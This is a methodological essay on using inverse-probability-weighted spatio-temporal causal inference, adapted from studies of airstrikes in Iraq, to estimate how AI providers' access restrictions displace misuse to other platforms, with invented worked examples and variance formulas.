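Two years of weekly data and a four-week policy give 101 overlapping windows. Each window starts from the restrictions actually in place by then, so the average describes the fourth week of a policy that could have started at any point in the record, not two continuous years under the policy. If many determined users had already left a platform after earlier restrictions, another strict month would displace few people, and the average includes such months along with earlier ones. Papadogeorgou and colleagues note that the history before each window does not matter if no treatment has effects for longer than the policy lasts.

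$N_{Bt}$ also counts only the events in the last week of each window. To find the total effect of a strict month, an analyst would have to add the effects for policies lasting one, two, three and four weeks.

### From expected counts to an effect

The effect of replacing a looser policy $F''$ with a stricter policy $F'$ is the difference between the two averages:

$$\tau_B(F',F'',L)=N_B(F',L)-N_B(F'',L)$$

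A negative $\tau_B$ means that the stricter policy reduces misuse in $B$. Mukaigawara and colleagues use the same order of subtraction, but Papadogeorgou and colleagues subtract the first policy from the second, so the same symbol has the opposite sign in their paper.

The choice of $B$ determines which part of the effect $\tau_B$ measures. If $B$ is the restricted cell, $\tau_B$ is the change in misuse where the restriction applies, which is −40 in the example. If $B$ is all the other cells, it is the change elsewhere, +14. If $B$ is every cell, it is the net effect, −26. The cells in $B$ don't have to be related, just as a region in the Iraq study could combine the suburbs of two distant cities. An analyst could group all open-weight models in one set and all video generators in another, and look for displacement into each, as long as someone logs misuse there.

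### Coding access restrictions as treatments

An airstrike is over in moments, but an access restriction usually stays in force, so an analyst can code it in two ways. The first records the action, with a 1 in a cell only for the week when the provider tightened access. The second records the state, with a 1 for every week the restriction is in force. With daily data, Anthropic's withdrawal of its two models would be one tightening action under the first coding and 19 days of restriction under the second.

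A four-week policy means something different depending on whether the analyst codes actions or states. If the analyst codes actions, it means four weeks in which the provider is more likely to tighten access, and the lasting effect of each action is carryover. This suits batches of account suspensions. If the analyst codes states, it means four weeks in which the restriction is more likely to be in force, which suits a feature that the provider switches on and off. An analyst who codes actions also has to record steps that loosen access, because otherwise a block that the provider lifted after a day looks the same as one it kept for a year.

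*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) is a precedent for coding access to AI by place and week. It studied Change.org, which gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. The study defined the treatment as access to the tool rather than use of it, though it estimated that users with access wrote more than half of their petitions with the tool. The equivalent for restrictions is to code what the provider did rather than how many people it stopped, because that number depends on how many tried, which is partly a result of the restriction. The study is not a precedent for handling spillover, because it used Australia as a comparison group.

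A stricter filter, a regional block and a batch of suspensions could also have different effects on displacement, since a suspended user loses the whole service and a user blocked by a filter loses one function. An analyst who codes all of them as 1 will estimate the effect of whatever mixture the provider tends to use. Separate codes avoid this but leave fewer examples of each. In the Iraq study, Papadogeorgou and colleagues left "shows of force", simulated bombing runs in which aircraft release no weapons, out of the treatment and adjusted for them separately. An analyst could do the same with a public warning that a provider will soon tighten access, because some users may leave before the restriction starts.

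Papadogeorgou and colleagues assumed that attacks did not affect airstrikes on the same day, and that airstrikes affected attacks only from the next day on. Weekly AI data could violate both assumptions. A surge of misuse on Monday could prompt a restriction on Thursday, and that week's count would include both the misuse that prompted the restriction and any misuse the restriction affected. Daily data reduce the problem. If only weekly counts exist, an analyst can match each week's restrictions with the following week's misuse, but the recorded history must then include the surge that prompted the restriction.

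### Three ways to change a policy

In slides on the method, Mukaigawara and colleagues list three kinds of change: the number of treatments, their distribution and how many periods a policy lasts.

To change only the number, Papadogeorgou and colleagues first estimated where airstrikes tended to fall, using data from January to September 2006 that they then left out of the main analysis. They multiplied this baseline by a constant $c$, so that the expected number of strikes rose from one to as many as six a day while the geographical pattern stayed the same. For cells, the equivalent is

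$$h_j=c\,p_j$$

where $h_j$ is the expected number of tightening actions in cell $j$ in a week and $p_j$ is that cell's share of past actions. If text, image and video services had 50%, 30% and 20% of past actions, doubling $c$ from 1 to 2 raises the expected numbers from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 a week to 1, 0.6 and 0.4.

Changing the distribution means aiming the same number of actions elsewhere. Papadogeorgou and colleagues held the expected number of strikes at three a day and shifted them towards the centre of Baghdad. Mukaigawara and colleagues held it at five and shifted them towards small and medium-sized cities without American bases. With cells, the new shares can be

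$$p_j(\alpha)=\frac{p_j\,d_j^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k\,d_k^{\alpha}}$$

where $d_j$ is a priority score and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the policy follows it. If video has a score of 2 and the others have 1, video's share of the actions rises from 20% to 33% at $\alpha=1$ and to 67% at $\alpha=3$. In the Baghdad policy the score fell with distance from the city centre. An analyst of AI restrictions would need some other basis, such as the number of active users in each cell.

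This second kind of change can have an effect that looks like displacement but is only partly that. If a provider moves restrictions from text to video and text misuse rises, some of the rise may come from people who switched from video, and some may come from text users who now face fewer restrictions. The Baghdad policy has the same ambiguity, because more strikes on Baghdad meant fewer in the rest of the country.

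Duration is the third. Papadogeorgou and colleagues compared policies lasting 1, 3, 7 and 30 days, and Mukaigawara and colleagues used every length from 1 to 14 days. A variant, the lagged intervention, changes only the first period of the window and returns to the baseline for the rest. With weekly data and $L=8$, this would measure how much stricter access in the first week changes misuse in the eighth. Lagged effects could help distinguish restrictions that postpone misuse from those that end it. After the booter seizures of December 2022, worldwide attack counts recovered within about six weeks, so a comparison that stopped at week three would have missed the recovery.

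A policy can combine these changes. It can also start from the provider's actual behaviour, for example by doubling the odds that the provider acts in any given week. Mukaigawara and colleagues warn that estimates become imprecise when the policy differs greatly from what happened. A provider that has tightened access about once a month can learn something about the effect of tightening it twice a month, but little about the effect of tightening it every day.

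### The displacement ratio and the net effect

Let $R$ be the restricted cell and $E$ all the others. The displacement ratio and the net effect are

$$D=-\frac{\tau_E}{\tau_R},\qquad \tau_{\text{all}}=\tau_R+\tau_E=\tau_R(1-D)$$

In the example with platforms P and Q, $D$ is 14/40, or 0.35, and the net effect is 26 fewer events a week. The 14 and the 40 are effects averaged over the whole record before dividing, because averaging weekly ratios would give weeks with almost no effect a large and arbitrary influence.

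For $D$ to measure displacement, the stricter and looser policies must differ only in the restricted cell. If the stricter policy also made restrictions on Q more likely, those restrictions would reduce misuse on Q and hide some of the arrivals from P. However, keeping the probabilities for Q the same leaves out Q's own reaction. Q may tighten access itself after an influx of abusive users, and the net effect of P's restriction would then differ from $\tau_{\text{all}}$.

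The displacement ratio also depends on how strict the other cells are. In the table, restricting P sends 50 events to Q when Q is unrestricted but only 20 when Q is restricted, while misuse on P falls by 100 either way. The ratio is therefore 0.5 if Q is never restricted, 0.2 if it always is, and 0.35 if it is restricted half the time. A ratio from a period when most providers were lax would overstate displacement in a stricter period, even if users had not changed.

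Like the weighted displacement quotient, the ratio is unstable when the restriction has little effect in its own cell. The following invented restrictions all displace 40% of the misuse they remove. The analyst estimates the rise elsewhere correctly but may misjudge the fall in the restricted cell by up to 8 events.

| True fall in restricted cell | True rise elsewhere | Range of estimated ratio | Range of estimated net effect |
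|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0.34 to 0.48 | −38 to −22 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.29 to 0.67 | −20 to −4 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.22 to 2.0 | −14 to +2 |

The uncertainty in the net effect is 16 events wide in every row, but the range of the ratio grows from 0.14 to almost 1.8. For small errors, the variance of the estimated ratio is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat D)\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau_E)+D^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau_R)+2D\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\tau_E,\hat\tau_R)}{\tau_R^2}$$

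so, for a given ratio and given errors in the two effects, halving the fall in the restricted cell doubles the standard error. When the confidence interval for $\tau_R$ includes zero, this approximation breaks down too, because the data can't rule out a fall so small that the ratio has no upper limit.

The sign of $D$ can also mislead. $D$ is −0.4 if a restriction prevents 50 events in its own cell and 20 elsewhere, but also if it backfires and adds 50 events in its own cell and 20 elsewhere. An analyst should therefore report $\tau_R$ and $\tau_E$ alongside the ratio, and omit the ratio if $\tau_R$ is not clearly negative.

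The net effect is more useful for choosing between policies anyway. *Policy relevance of causal quantities in networks* (Loomba and Eckles, 2025) shows that many common measures of spillover cannot identify the best policy, even when researchers know them exactly. In one of its examples, people do best on average when exactly one of their neighbours receives a treatment. A decision-maker can't work out whom to treat from this, because in many networks no assignment gives everyone exactly one treated neighbour. Similarly, a regulator could not work out how many platforms to restrict from the average level of misuse on platforms with exactly one restricted rival.

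Loomba and Eckles recommend comparing the expected average outcome under each policy. The difference between two policies' averages, multiplied by the number of cells, is the net effect. This comparison is enough to choose the best policy if the decision-maker cares about the sum of the outcomes and knows what each policy costs. The ratio of displaced to removed events can rank policies wrongly. A restriction that removes 50 events and displaces 20 has a ratio of 0.4 and prevents 30 events on balance. One that removes 200 and displaces 120 has a higher ratio, 0.6, but prevents 80.

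### Cells in place of distance

Papadogeorgou and colleagues smooth each day's map of attacks before weighting it, spreading each attack over the surrounding area so that places near many attacks get high values. This lets them map where a policy would raise or lower violence. But smoothing requires a measure of distance, and there is no such measure between cells.

Smoothing over an invented distance, such as one based on the number of users that two services share, would transfer part of the fall in the restricted cell to the services most like it. Displaced users probably choose those services, so the smoothing would hide some of the displacement. Papadogeorgou and colleagues point out that an analyst can skip the smoothing and count the events in $B$, and that the resulting estimator has the same large-sample properties.

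*geocausal*, a free package for the statistical language R by Mukaigawara, Zhou and colleagues, now includes tools that evaluate stochastic policies for discrete spatial or administrative units as well as for points on a map. Before using them on AI cells, an analyst would have to check which assumptions about spillover between units they rely on, because assuming none would rule out displacement from the start.

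The Iraq researchers object to studies that divide continuous territory into arbitrary districts, because the results can change with the boundaries. This objection is weaker for the cells used here, since the boundaries between providers and between image and video tools are real, and restrictions often follow them. Regions are more arbitrary, and so is the decision to count a company's website and its app as one service or two.

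These decisions can change the displacement ratio. Suppose a restriction on Grok within X removes 100 misuse events there, of which 40 move to Grok's website and 20 to other companies. If X and the website are separate cells, the ratio is 60/100, or 0.6. If the analyst merges them into one Grok cell, that cell falls by 60 events and the others rise by 20, so the ratio is 20/60, or 0.33, although the net effect is still 40 fewer events.

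Kresin, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Causal inference for spatiotemporal point processes in the presence of outcome spillover*, require researchers to fix the cells in advance, without using the outcome data. Someone who drew the boundaries after seeing where misuse rose could produce a high or low ratio at will. Kresin and colleagues also warn that counting events by cell discards their exact times and places, which in their approach carry information about how one event triggers another. In their study of wastewater injection and earthquakes in Oklahoma, they assign treatment by cell but keep each earthquake's exact time and location. Estimators that weight whole periods don't need to model how events trigger one another, but exact times would still help an analyst tell whether misuse rose before or after a restriction.

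### A common unit of harm

The Iraq study estimated effects on roadside bombs and rifle fire separately, though both were insurgent attacks. Misuse of AI varies much more. A sum over all cells might add fake nudes to phishing emails and cloned voices, and one video may do more damage than a hundred pictures. Records also use different units that can't meaningfully be added together. AI Forensics counted images, whereas OpenAI's report on malicious uses describes whole operations, each of which can involve many outputs.

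The first step is to convert the records to one kind of event, such as a harmful output or a person harmed. The second is to give each cell a weight $v_j$ for the average harm of an event there, so that the net effect on harm is

$$\tau^{\text{harm}}=\sum_j v_j\,\tau_j$$

where $\tau_j$ is the effect on the number of events in cell $j$. Suppose a restriction on image editing prevents 100 fake images a week and causes 30 fake videos. If a video is as harmful as an image, harm falls by 70 units. If a video is four times as harmful, harm rises by 20 units. The event counts are identical in both cases, so better data on misuse would not settle which of them is right.

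People will disagree about the weights, so an analyst can report the relative weight at which the conclusion changes. Here the restriction reduces harm as long as a fake video is less than about 3.3 times as harmful as a fake image. A reader who thinks videos are twice as bad can accept the restriction without settling on an exact figure. With several modalities there is no single such value, but the analyst can still publish the effect for each modality and let readers apply their own weights.

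Even within one modality, a single weight is valid only if the average harm per event stays the same. A restriction can change that average by changing which users remain. For example, a filter that stops casual users may leave fewer images but a larger share made for blackmail. A weight based on the old mixture would then overstate the reduction in harm.

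## Estimating the effect by inverse probability weighting

The expected number of misuse events under a policy is an average over many patterns of restrictions, most of which never happened. Papadogeorgou and colleagues estimate it from the patterns that did happen, giving more weight to periods whose restrictions were more likely under the policy than in reality. In ordinary inverse probability weighting, each weight is one divided by the probability of the treatment that occurred. For a stochastic intervention, the numerator is instead the probability of that treatment under the policy.

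### An example with eight weeks

In this invented example, Provider A runs an image tool and switches between a normal filter and a strict one. Provider B runs a similar tool and never changes its rules. Four of the eight weeks are high-risk, perhaps because a fake image has just gone viral, and A is strict in three of them. A is strict in one of the four low-risk weeks. Suppose these shares match the true probabilities that A is strict, 0.75 in high-risk weeks and 0.25 in low-risk weeks. The last two columns show the weights for two policies, one that makes A strict with probability 0.8 every week and one that does so with probability 0.2.

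| Risk | Filter | Weeks | Misuse on A per week | Misuse on B per week | Weight, 0.8 policy | Weight, 0.2 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strict | 3 | 60 | 60 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| High | Normal | 1 | 100 | 40 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Low | Strict | 1 | 24 | 28 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| Low | Normal | 3 | 40 | 20 | 0.27 | 1.07 |

Three of the four strict weeks were high-risk, compared with one of the four normal weeks, and high-risk weeks have more misuse on both platforms. An unweighted comparison therefore mixes the effect of the filter with the effect of risk. Without weights, misuse on A averages 51 events in strict weeks and 55 in normal weeks, while misuse on B averages 52 in strict weeks and 25 in normal weeks. The strict filter thus seems to remove 4 events per week from A and add 27 to B, a displacement ratio of almost 7.

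The weights correct for this. A strict week in the low-risk group gets a weight of 0.8/0.25 = 3.2, because the 0.8 policy would produce such weeks 3.2 times as often as A did. A normal week in the same group gets 0.2/0.75 = 0.27. Expected misuse on A under the 0.8 policy is then

$$\frac{1}{8}\left(3\cdot\frac{0.8}{0.75}\cdot 60+\frac{0.2}{0.25}\cdot 100+\frac{0.8}{0.25}\cdot 24+3\cdot\frac{0.2}{0.75}\cdot 40\right)=47.6$$

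The same calculation for the other policy and for platform B gives the full comparison.

| | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected misuse per week, 0.2 policy | 64.4 | 32.8 | 97.2 |
| Expected misuse per week, 0.8 policy | 47.6 | 41.2 | 88.8 |
| Effect of the stricter policy | −16.8 | +8.4 | −8.4 |

Half of the misuse that leaves A reappears on B, so total misuse falls. In the raw averages, it had appeared to rise by 23 events.

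We can check the answer because the example is invented. A strict filter removes 40 events from A in a high-risk week and 16 in a low-risk one, or 28 on average. The stricter policy raises the probability that the filter is strict by 0.6, so it removes an average of 0.6 × 28 = 16.8 events per week from A. On B, a strict filter adds 20 events in a high-risk week and 8 in a low-risk one, or 14 on average, so the stricter policy adds an average of 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 per week.

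### The general procedure

The analyst first models how restrictions come about. The propensity score $e_t(w)$ is the probability of the pattern $w$ in week $t$, given the history $H_{t-1}$, which contains earlier restrictions, earlier misuse counts and anything else recorded before that week's decisions. Mukaigawara and colleagues model airstrikes in Iraq as a Poisson process, in which the expected number of strikes in each place depends on population, aid spending, distance from roads, rivers and cities, and the airstrikes and attacks of the previous 1, 7 and 30 days.

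For cells, a logistic regression could do the same job:

$$\log\frac{p_{jt}}{1-p_{jt}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log(1+Y_{j,t-1})+\beta_2W_{j,t-1}+\beta_3X_{jt}$$

Here $p_{jt}$ is the probability of a restriction in cell $j$, $Y_{j,t-1}$ is the previous week's misuse there, $W_{j,t-1}$ indicates whether the cell was already restricted, and $X_{jt}$ might measure press coverage or warnings from regulators. The probability of the whole pattern is the product of $p_{jt}$ for every cell with a restriction and $1-p_{jt}$ for every cell without one. If three cells have restriction probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability that only the first is restricted is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

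The product is correct only if decisions in different cells are independent given the history. If a company always restricts its website and app together, those decisions are not independent, and the analyst would need to model them jointly. According to Mukaigawara and colleagues, the framework can work with propensity models in which treatments depend on one another.

Papadogeorgou and colleagues suggest a test of the propensity model. If the model is right, the recorded history should not help predict the restrictions once the propensity score is known. In the eight-week example, high-risk weeks make up 75% of the strict weeks before weighting. Weighting each week by one divided by the probability of what A did makes their share 50% in both the strict and the normal weeks. If a factor such as press coverage still differed between the two groups after weighting, the model would probably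 be wrong.

The analyst then chooses a policy with probabilities $f(w)$ and computes the ratio $f(W_t)/e_t(W_t)$ for the pattern that occurred each week. When the policy lasts $L$ weeks, the weight is the product of the last $L$ ratios:

$$\zeta_t=\prod_{j=t-L+1}^{t}\frac{f(W_j)}{e_j(W_j)}$$

In the example, a three-week window with a strict high-risk week, a strict low-risk week and a normal low-risk week would get a weight of 1.07 × 3.2 × 0.27, or about 0.91. A window of three strict low-risk weeks would get a weight of 32.8, and a few windows like that can dominate the average.

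Multiplying the ratios also accounts for feedback between restrictions and misuse. Suppose a restriction in week 1 reduces misuse in week 2, which makes a second restriction that week less likely. A regression that controls for misuse in week 2 would remove part of the first restriction's effect, while one that ignores it would leave the second restriction confounded. Weighting uses misuse in week 2 only to estimate the probability of that week's restriction, so the outcome keeps the full effect of the first restriction.

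The last steps are to multiply each week's misuse count in $B$, the chosen set of cells, by the week's weight and average the results:

$$\hat N_B(F,L)=\frac{1}{T-L+1}\sum_{t=L}^{T}\zeta_t\,N_B(Y_t)$$

Doing this for both policies and subtracting gives the estimated effect $\hat\tau_B$.

For events on a map, Papadogeorgou and colleagues use kernel smoothing, a step that cells don't need. They turn each day's attacks into a smooth surface and apply the day's weight to that surface instead of to a count. The volume under the weighted surface within a region estimates the number of attacks there. Smoothing spreads part of an attack near the region's border to the wrong side, so they smooth less as the record grows longer and assume that attacks close to the border are rare.

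### Leaving other providers free to react

If the treatment includes every provider's restrictions, a policy needs a probability for each provider, and the weight includes a ratio for each. But an analyst may want to change only provider A. *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Spatio-Temporal Causal Inference* (Zhou, Imai and colleagues, 2024) extends the framework to adaptive policies, whose probabilities can depend on the recorded history. A policy could then make A strict with probability 0.8 and keep the other providers' actual probabilities. Those probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight, so they cancel, and only A's ratio remains.

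This makes the weights less variable. It also lets a policy lasting several weeks include the other providers' reactions to users arriving from A, which fixed probabilities leave out. That is closer to what would happen under a regulator who can bind only one company.

### Why no model of spillover is necessary

The key to the method is a short calculation. Papadogeorgou, Imai and colleagues, in *Supplementary Appendix for “Causal Inference with Spatio-Temporal Data”*, show that the weighted count is right on average for any region. For a policy lasting one week,

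$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(W_t)}{e_t(W_t)}N_B(Y_t)\right]=\sum_w e_t(w)\,\frac{f(w)}{e_t(w)}\,N_B\big(Y_t(w)\big)=\sum_w f(w)\,N_B\big(Y_t(w)\big)$$

where $Y_t(w)$ is the potential outcome if week $t$ has pattern $w$ after the restrictions that had already occurred, and the average is over the patterns that could have occurred that week. Each pattern occurs with probability $e_t(w)$, and the weight divides by the same probability, so the two cancel. What remains is the expected count under the policy.

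In a low-risk week in the example, A's filter is strict with probability 0.25, which gives a weighted count on A of 3.2 × 24 = 76.8. It is normal with probability 0.75, which gives a weighted count of 0.267 × 40 = 10.7. The average of these counts, weighted by their probabilities, is 27.2. This matches what the 0.8 policy would produce, since 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 40 = 27.2. For B, the same weights give 26.4, which equals 0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 20.

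The weights depend on the restrictions, not on $B$, because the estimator treats the whole pattern of restrictions as one treatment and the whole list of misuse counts as one outcome. If an analyst later obtains counts from a platform nobody had considered, the weights for A and B also apply to it. The calculation does not use the distance between platforms, the number of users they share or the time people take to switch.

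An alternative is to model the outcome by predicting misuse in each cell from the restrictions in all cells. Papadogeorgou and colleagues rejected this because the model would have to describe spillover and carryover correctly. Kresin and colleagues build such a model for events in space and time and fit it by maximum likelihood. *Natural Disasters and the Nonprofit Sector* (2026) uses panel data, which follow many units over time, and requires the researcher to know the network along which effects spread. Nobody knows that network beforehand for AI misuse.

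Weighting requires an accurate model of providers' decisions instead. This model is probably easier to build, because a few companies make the decisions and can document their reasons, whereas displaced users are numerous and have an incentive to hide. However, a provider that refuses to share its reasons removes much of this advantage.

### The two assumptions

Papadogeorgou and colleagues call their first assumption unconfoundedness. In their notation,

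$$f(W_t\mid \overline{W}_{t-1},\mathcal{Y}_T,\mathcal{X}_T)=f(W_t\mid H_{t-1})$$

On the left, $\overline{W}_{t-1}$ contains all earlier treatments, $\mathcal{Y}_T$ contains the potential outcomes for every period under every possible sequence of treatments, and $\mathcal{X}_T$ contains the potential values of the other confounders. The equation means that, given the recorded history, none of these potential values help predict the next restriction. A provider that tightens access after a confidential tip about a planned fraud campaign violates the assumption unless the tip is in the record.

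The usual version of this assumption, sequential ignorability, covers only future potential outcomes. The stronger version also covers past ones, because the data come from a single series instead of many independent units. For example, a provider might have tested a strict filter on a small group of users last month and learned how misuse would have changed if everyone had had it. If the provider uses that test to decide this week's restriction, and the analyst has no record of the test, the restriction depends on a past potential outcome.

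Bounded relative overlap is the second assumption. There must be a constant $\delta_W>0$ such that

$$e_t(w)>\delta_W f(w)$$

for every pattern $w$ and every period. This keeps each ratio $f/e$ below $1/\delta_W$. In the example, the smallest value of $e/f$ is 0.25/0.8 = 0.3125, so any $\delta_W$ below that works, and no weekly weight can exceed 3.2. If A had never been strict in a low-risk week because it never would be, $e$ would be zero there, and the data could not support any policy that is sometimes strict in such weeks.

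Twenty cells have about a million possible patterns, most of them very unlikely in any given week. Overlap can still hold, as long as the policy doesn't make any pattern far more likely relative to its original probability. On a map with infinitely many possible targets, this condition rules out a policy of bombing one exact set of points with certainty. With a finite list of cells, the policy "always restrict A" is acceptable if the probability that A would act never came close to zero, although its weights are larger than those of a milder policy.

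An analyst can also choose a policy that satisfies the condition automatically. In *Exhaustive adjustment-set selection and causal effects for distribution-valued outcomes*, one option is to multiply the odds of treatment by a constant $\kappa$. If A's actual probability of being strict is $e$, the ratios for strict and normal weeks are

$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa e+1-e}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{\kappa e+1-e}$$

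and neither can exceed the larger of $\kappa$ and $1/\kappa$. Doubling the odds in the example gives strict weeks weights of 1.14 (high-risk) and 1.6 (low-risk), compared with 1.07 and 3.2 under the 0.8 policy. That paper assumes that units do not affect one another, but the inequality is simple algebra and holds for one provider's restrictions here as well. However, if A would almost never act in calm weeks, doubling the odds barely changes its behaviour there, so the estimate says little about strictness in calm weeks.

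### Normalising the weights

When the weights are calculated from the true probabilities, their expected average is one, but their average in a particular data set can be far from one. In the example, they add up to 8 over eight weeks because A's behaviour matched its probabilities exactly. If A had by chance been strict in two low-risk weeks instead of one, with the probability still 0.25, the weights would have added up to 10.9 for the 0.8 policy and 7.7 for the 0.2 policy.

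If a platform C has 1,000 misuse events every week, whatever A does, the plain estimator would put C's expected misuse at 1,367 events under the stricter policy and 967 under the looser one. The difference would look like 400 displaced events a week, although A's filter has no effect on C. A displacement study adds up many cells that a restriction barely affects, so such errors could easily exceed the real displacement.

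The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of windows:

$$\hat N_B^{\,\text{Hájek}}(F,L)=\frac{\sum_{t=L}^{T}\zeta_t\,N_B(Y_t)}{\sum_{t=L}^{T}\zeta_t}$$

It puts C at 1,000 under both policies, so the false displacement disappears. The estimate for each policy always lies between the lowest and highest counts in the data. This version has a small bias in short series, which vanishes as the series grows. Papadogeorgou and colleagues used it for their results on Iraq because it had done better in their simulations.

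Normalising does not remove every error. The following table shows the estimates each method would give for A and B if A had been strict in that extra low-risk week.

| Method | Effect on A | Effect on B | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | −16.8 | +8.4 | 0.5 |
| Plain weighting, true probabilities | −5.6 | +18.8 | 3.4 |
| Hájek, true probabilities | −22.7 | +3.8 | 0.17 |
| Either version, probabilities estimated from the eight weeks | −16.8 | +8.4 | 0.5 |

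In the example, the estimated probabilities give a more accurate result than the true ones. A was strict in two of the four low-risk weeks, so an analyst who didn't know the true probability would estimate it at 0.5 instead of 0.25. This lowers the weight of each strict low-risk week from 3.2 to 1.6, which cancels the effect of having one more of them than expected. The cancellation is exact only because misuse in the example doesn't vary between weeks of the same type. But Papadogeorgou and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the plain estimator's variance is never higher with estimated propensity scores from a correctly specified model than with the true ones. Zhou and colleagues prove the same for the Hájek estimator.

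### What happens as the record grows

Misuse in one week is related to misuse in the weeks before, so formulas for independent observations don't apply. Papadogeorgou and colleagues treat all potential outcomes as fixed, which leaves the restrictions as the only source of chance. For a one-period policy, the error in each period's weighted count then averages zero given everything that came before. Statisticians call such errors a martingale difference sequence, and their average is approximately normal in a long series even though the outcomes are dependent. The main result is that, as $T$ grows,

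$$\sqrt{T}\left(\hat N_B(F,L)-N_B(F,L)\right)\to \mathcal{N}(0,v)$$

An analyst therefore needs a record four times as long to halve the standard error. The result also requires an upper limit on the number of events in a period and an average variance that converges over time. It still holds when the propensity scores are estimated, provided the propensity model has the correct form.

These theorems covered the plain estimator. For the Hájek version, the 2022 supplement gave only a heuristic, which multiplies the plain estimator's variance by the square of the ratio of the number of windows to the sum of the weights. Zhou and colleagues later proved that the Hájek estimator is consistent and approximately normal in large samples, and proposed a variance estimate that performs better in short series.

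The variance $v$ itself is impossible to estimate without further assumptions. It depends on how much a period's weighted count would vary across all the patterns that could have occurred, and only one of them did. Papadogeorgou and colleagues use an upper bound instead. A variance equals the average square minus the square of the average, so the average square alone can't be smaller than the variance, and the data do reveal the average square. For an effect, the bound is the average of the squared weekly estimates:

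$$\frac{1}{T-L+1}\sum_{t=L}^{T}\left[(\zeta'_t-\zeta''_t)\,N_B(Y_t)\right]^2$$

where $\zeta'_t$ and $\zeta''_t$ are the weights for the stricter and looser policies.

In the original eight-week example, the weekly estimates for A are +48 in a strict high-risk week, −240 in a normal high-risk week, +57.6 in a strict low-risk week and −32 in a normal low-risk week. They average −16.8 over the eight weeks. Their squares average 8,863, an upper bound on the variance that is only 4% above the true value of 8,529. The standard error is the square root of 8,863/8, or 33 events, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −82 to +48. Eight weeks are far too few for a conclusion. With 126 weeks of the same kind, the effect would be twice its standard error.

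That calculation is for plain weighting with known probabilities, and much of the variance comes from chance differences in how many weeks of each type were strict. Estimating the probabilities removes this part of the error but does not shrink the bound. An analyst who relies on the bound may therefore miss displacement that could have been detected from the data.

The bound may be too low for policies lasting more than one period. The proof in the supplement adds up the variances of the separate windows without including the covariances between them, which is correct for $L=1$. With $L=2$, the windows ending in weeks 5 and 6 both contain the ratio for week 5, so their errors can be correlated. Suppose misuse is the same every week, a provider is strict with probability 0.25 independently each week, and the policy raises this to 0.8 for two weeks. The large-sample variance of the plain estimator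 is then about a third higher than the bound. The Hájek estimator has no error in this special case, but its errors can also be correlated when misuse varies. An analyst can add the covariances between overlapping windows, a standard correction in time-series statistics.

### Only changes over time count

The method needs more data because it makes no assumptions about spillover. Two years of weekly records on 50 cells contain 5,200 misuse counts, but only 104 observations of the whole pattern. If one company has always been stricter than its rivals, the difference between them does not help to estimate the effect of strictness. Mukaigawara and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring variation between places may make the estimates less precise, but consider the robustness worth it.

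Switching from weekly to daily data increases the number of periods from 104 to 730, but it helps less than that increase suggests, because a restriction in force on Monday is almost certain to still be in force on Tuesday. On most days the provider makes no real decision, so those days add little information about what a different decision would have done. The number of times access tightens or loosens matters more than the number of periods.

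The 2022 supplement also describes a version for short records, in which the number of regions grows instead of the number of periods. It requires the regions to be independent. For AI services, this would mean dividing the market into many groups of platforms, such as services in different languages, with no users moving between groups. Spillover within a group could still take any form, but a user who switched languages to get around a restriction would violate the independence assumption.

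The choice of method therefore depends on how often access changes. *Exhaustive adjustment-set selection and causal effects for distribution-valued outcomes* applies its method to the expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each state made essentially one decision, so the evidence must come from comparing states, and the method assumes no spillover between them. A single permanent ban resembles this case. Airstrikes in Iraq recurred daily, so they are a closer match for a filter that a provider adjusts every few weeks.

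### The geocausal package

Mukaigawara and colleagues implemented the procedure in their R package, *geocausal*. Users supply the places and times of treatments and outcomes and specify the policies they want to compare. The package's main functions follow the estimator's steps.

| Step | Function |
|---|---|
| Summarise earlier treatments and outcomes | `get_hist` |
| Estimate the propensity score | `get_obs_dens` |
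| Test the propensity model | `dx_outpred`, `dx_supthin` |
| Define a policy | `get_cf_dens` |
| Smooth the outcomes | `smooth_ppp` |
| Compare two policies | `get_est` |
| Compute the variance bound | `get_var_bound` |
| Test sensitivity to unrecorded confounders | `get_sens` |

`dx_outpred` checks how well the propensity model predicts treatments in data not used to fit it. `dx_supthin` deletes events where the model predicts many and adds random ones where it predicts few. If the model is right, the resulting points are spread evenly over the map. Both tests and the sensitivity analysis, `get_sens`, are recent. The package's *NEWS* page on R-universe dates the tests to version 0.4.0 (February 2026) and lists `get_sens` under version 0.4.1.

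The functions in the table take points on a map as input. For discrete units such as cells, version 0.4.2 of the package, which Mukaigawara and colleagues released in June 2026, has `get_unit_ps` to estimate propensity scores, `get_policy_value` to evaluate a policy and `get_policy` to search for a good one. An analyst who can't find out which assumptions about spillover these functions depend on can do the calculation without the package, using a logistic regression for the restrictions, a product of ratios for each window and a weighted average for each cell.

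## How the estimator has performed in simulations and war data

The theorems behind the estimator apply to very long records, but real records of access restrictions will be short. Simulations can show how well the estimator works with a few hundred periods, because researchers who create the data know the true effect. Nobody knows the true effect of airstrikes in a real war, but the war studies show whether the method can detect displacement over distances not specified in advance.

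### Simulated airstrikes

Papadogeorgou and colleagues simulated airstrikes and insurgent attacks on a map of Iraq, with about 5.5 strikes and 31 attacks per period. The probability of a strike depended on two fixed features of each place, two factors that changed over time, and the strikes and attacks of the previous period. Attacks depended partly on the distance to the nearest strike in the current period or the three before it. The researchers generated 200 datasets at each of three lengths: 200, 400 and 500 periods. They evaluated policies that lasted 1, 3, 7 or 30 periods and set the expected number of strikes between 3 and 8 per period.

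An unadjusted estimator, which treated strikes as equally likely everywhere and at all times, was so inaccurate that the researchers left it out of their graphs. The weighted estimates were much closer to the truth and improved with longer time series, but plain IPW became less accurate for longer policies. The Hájek estimator normalises the weights, which reduced this problem without removing it, so it did well in most scenarios, even with only 200 periods.

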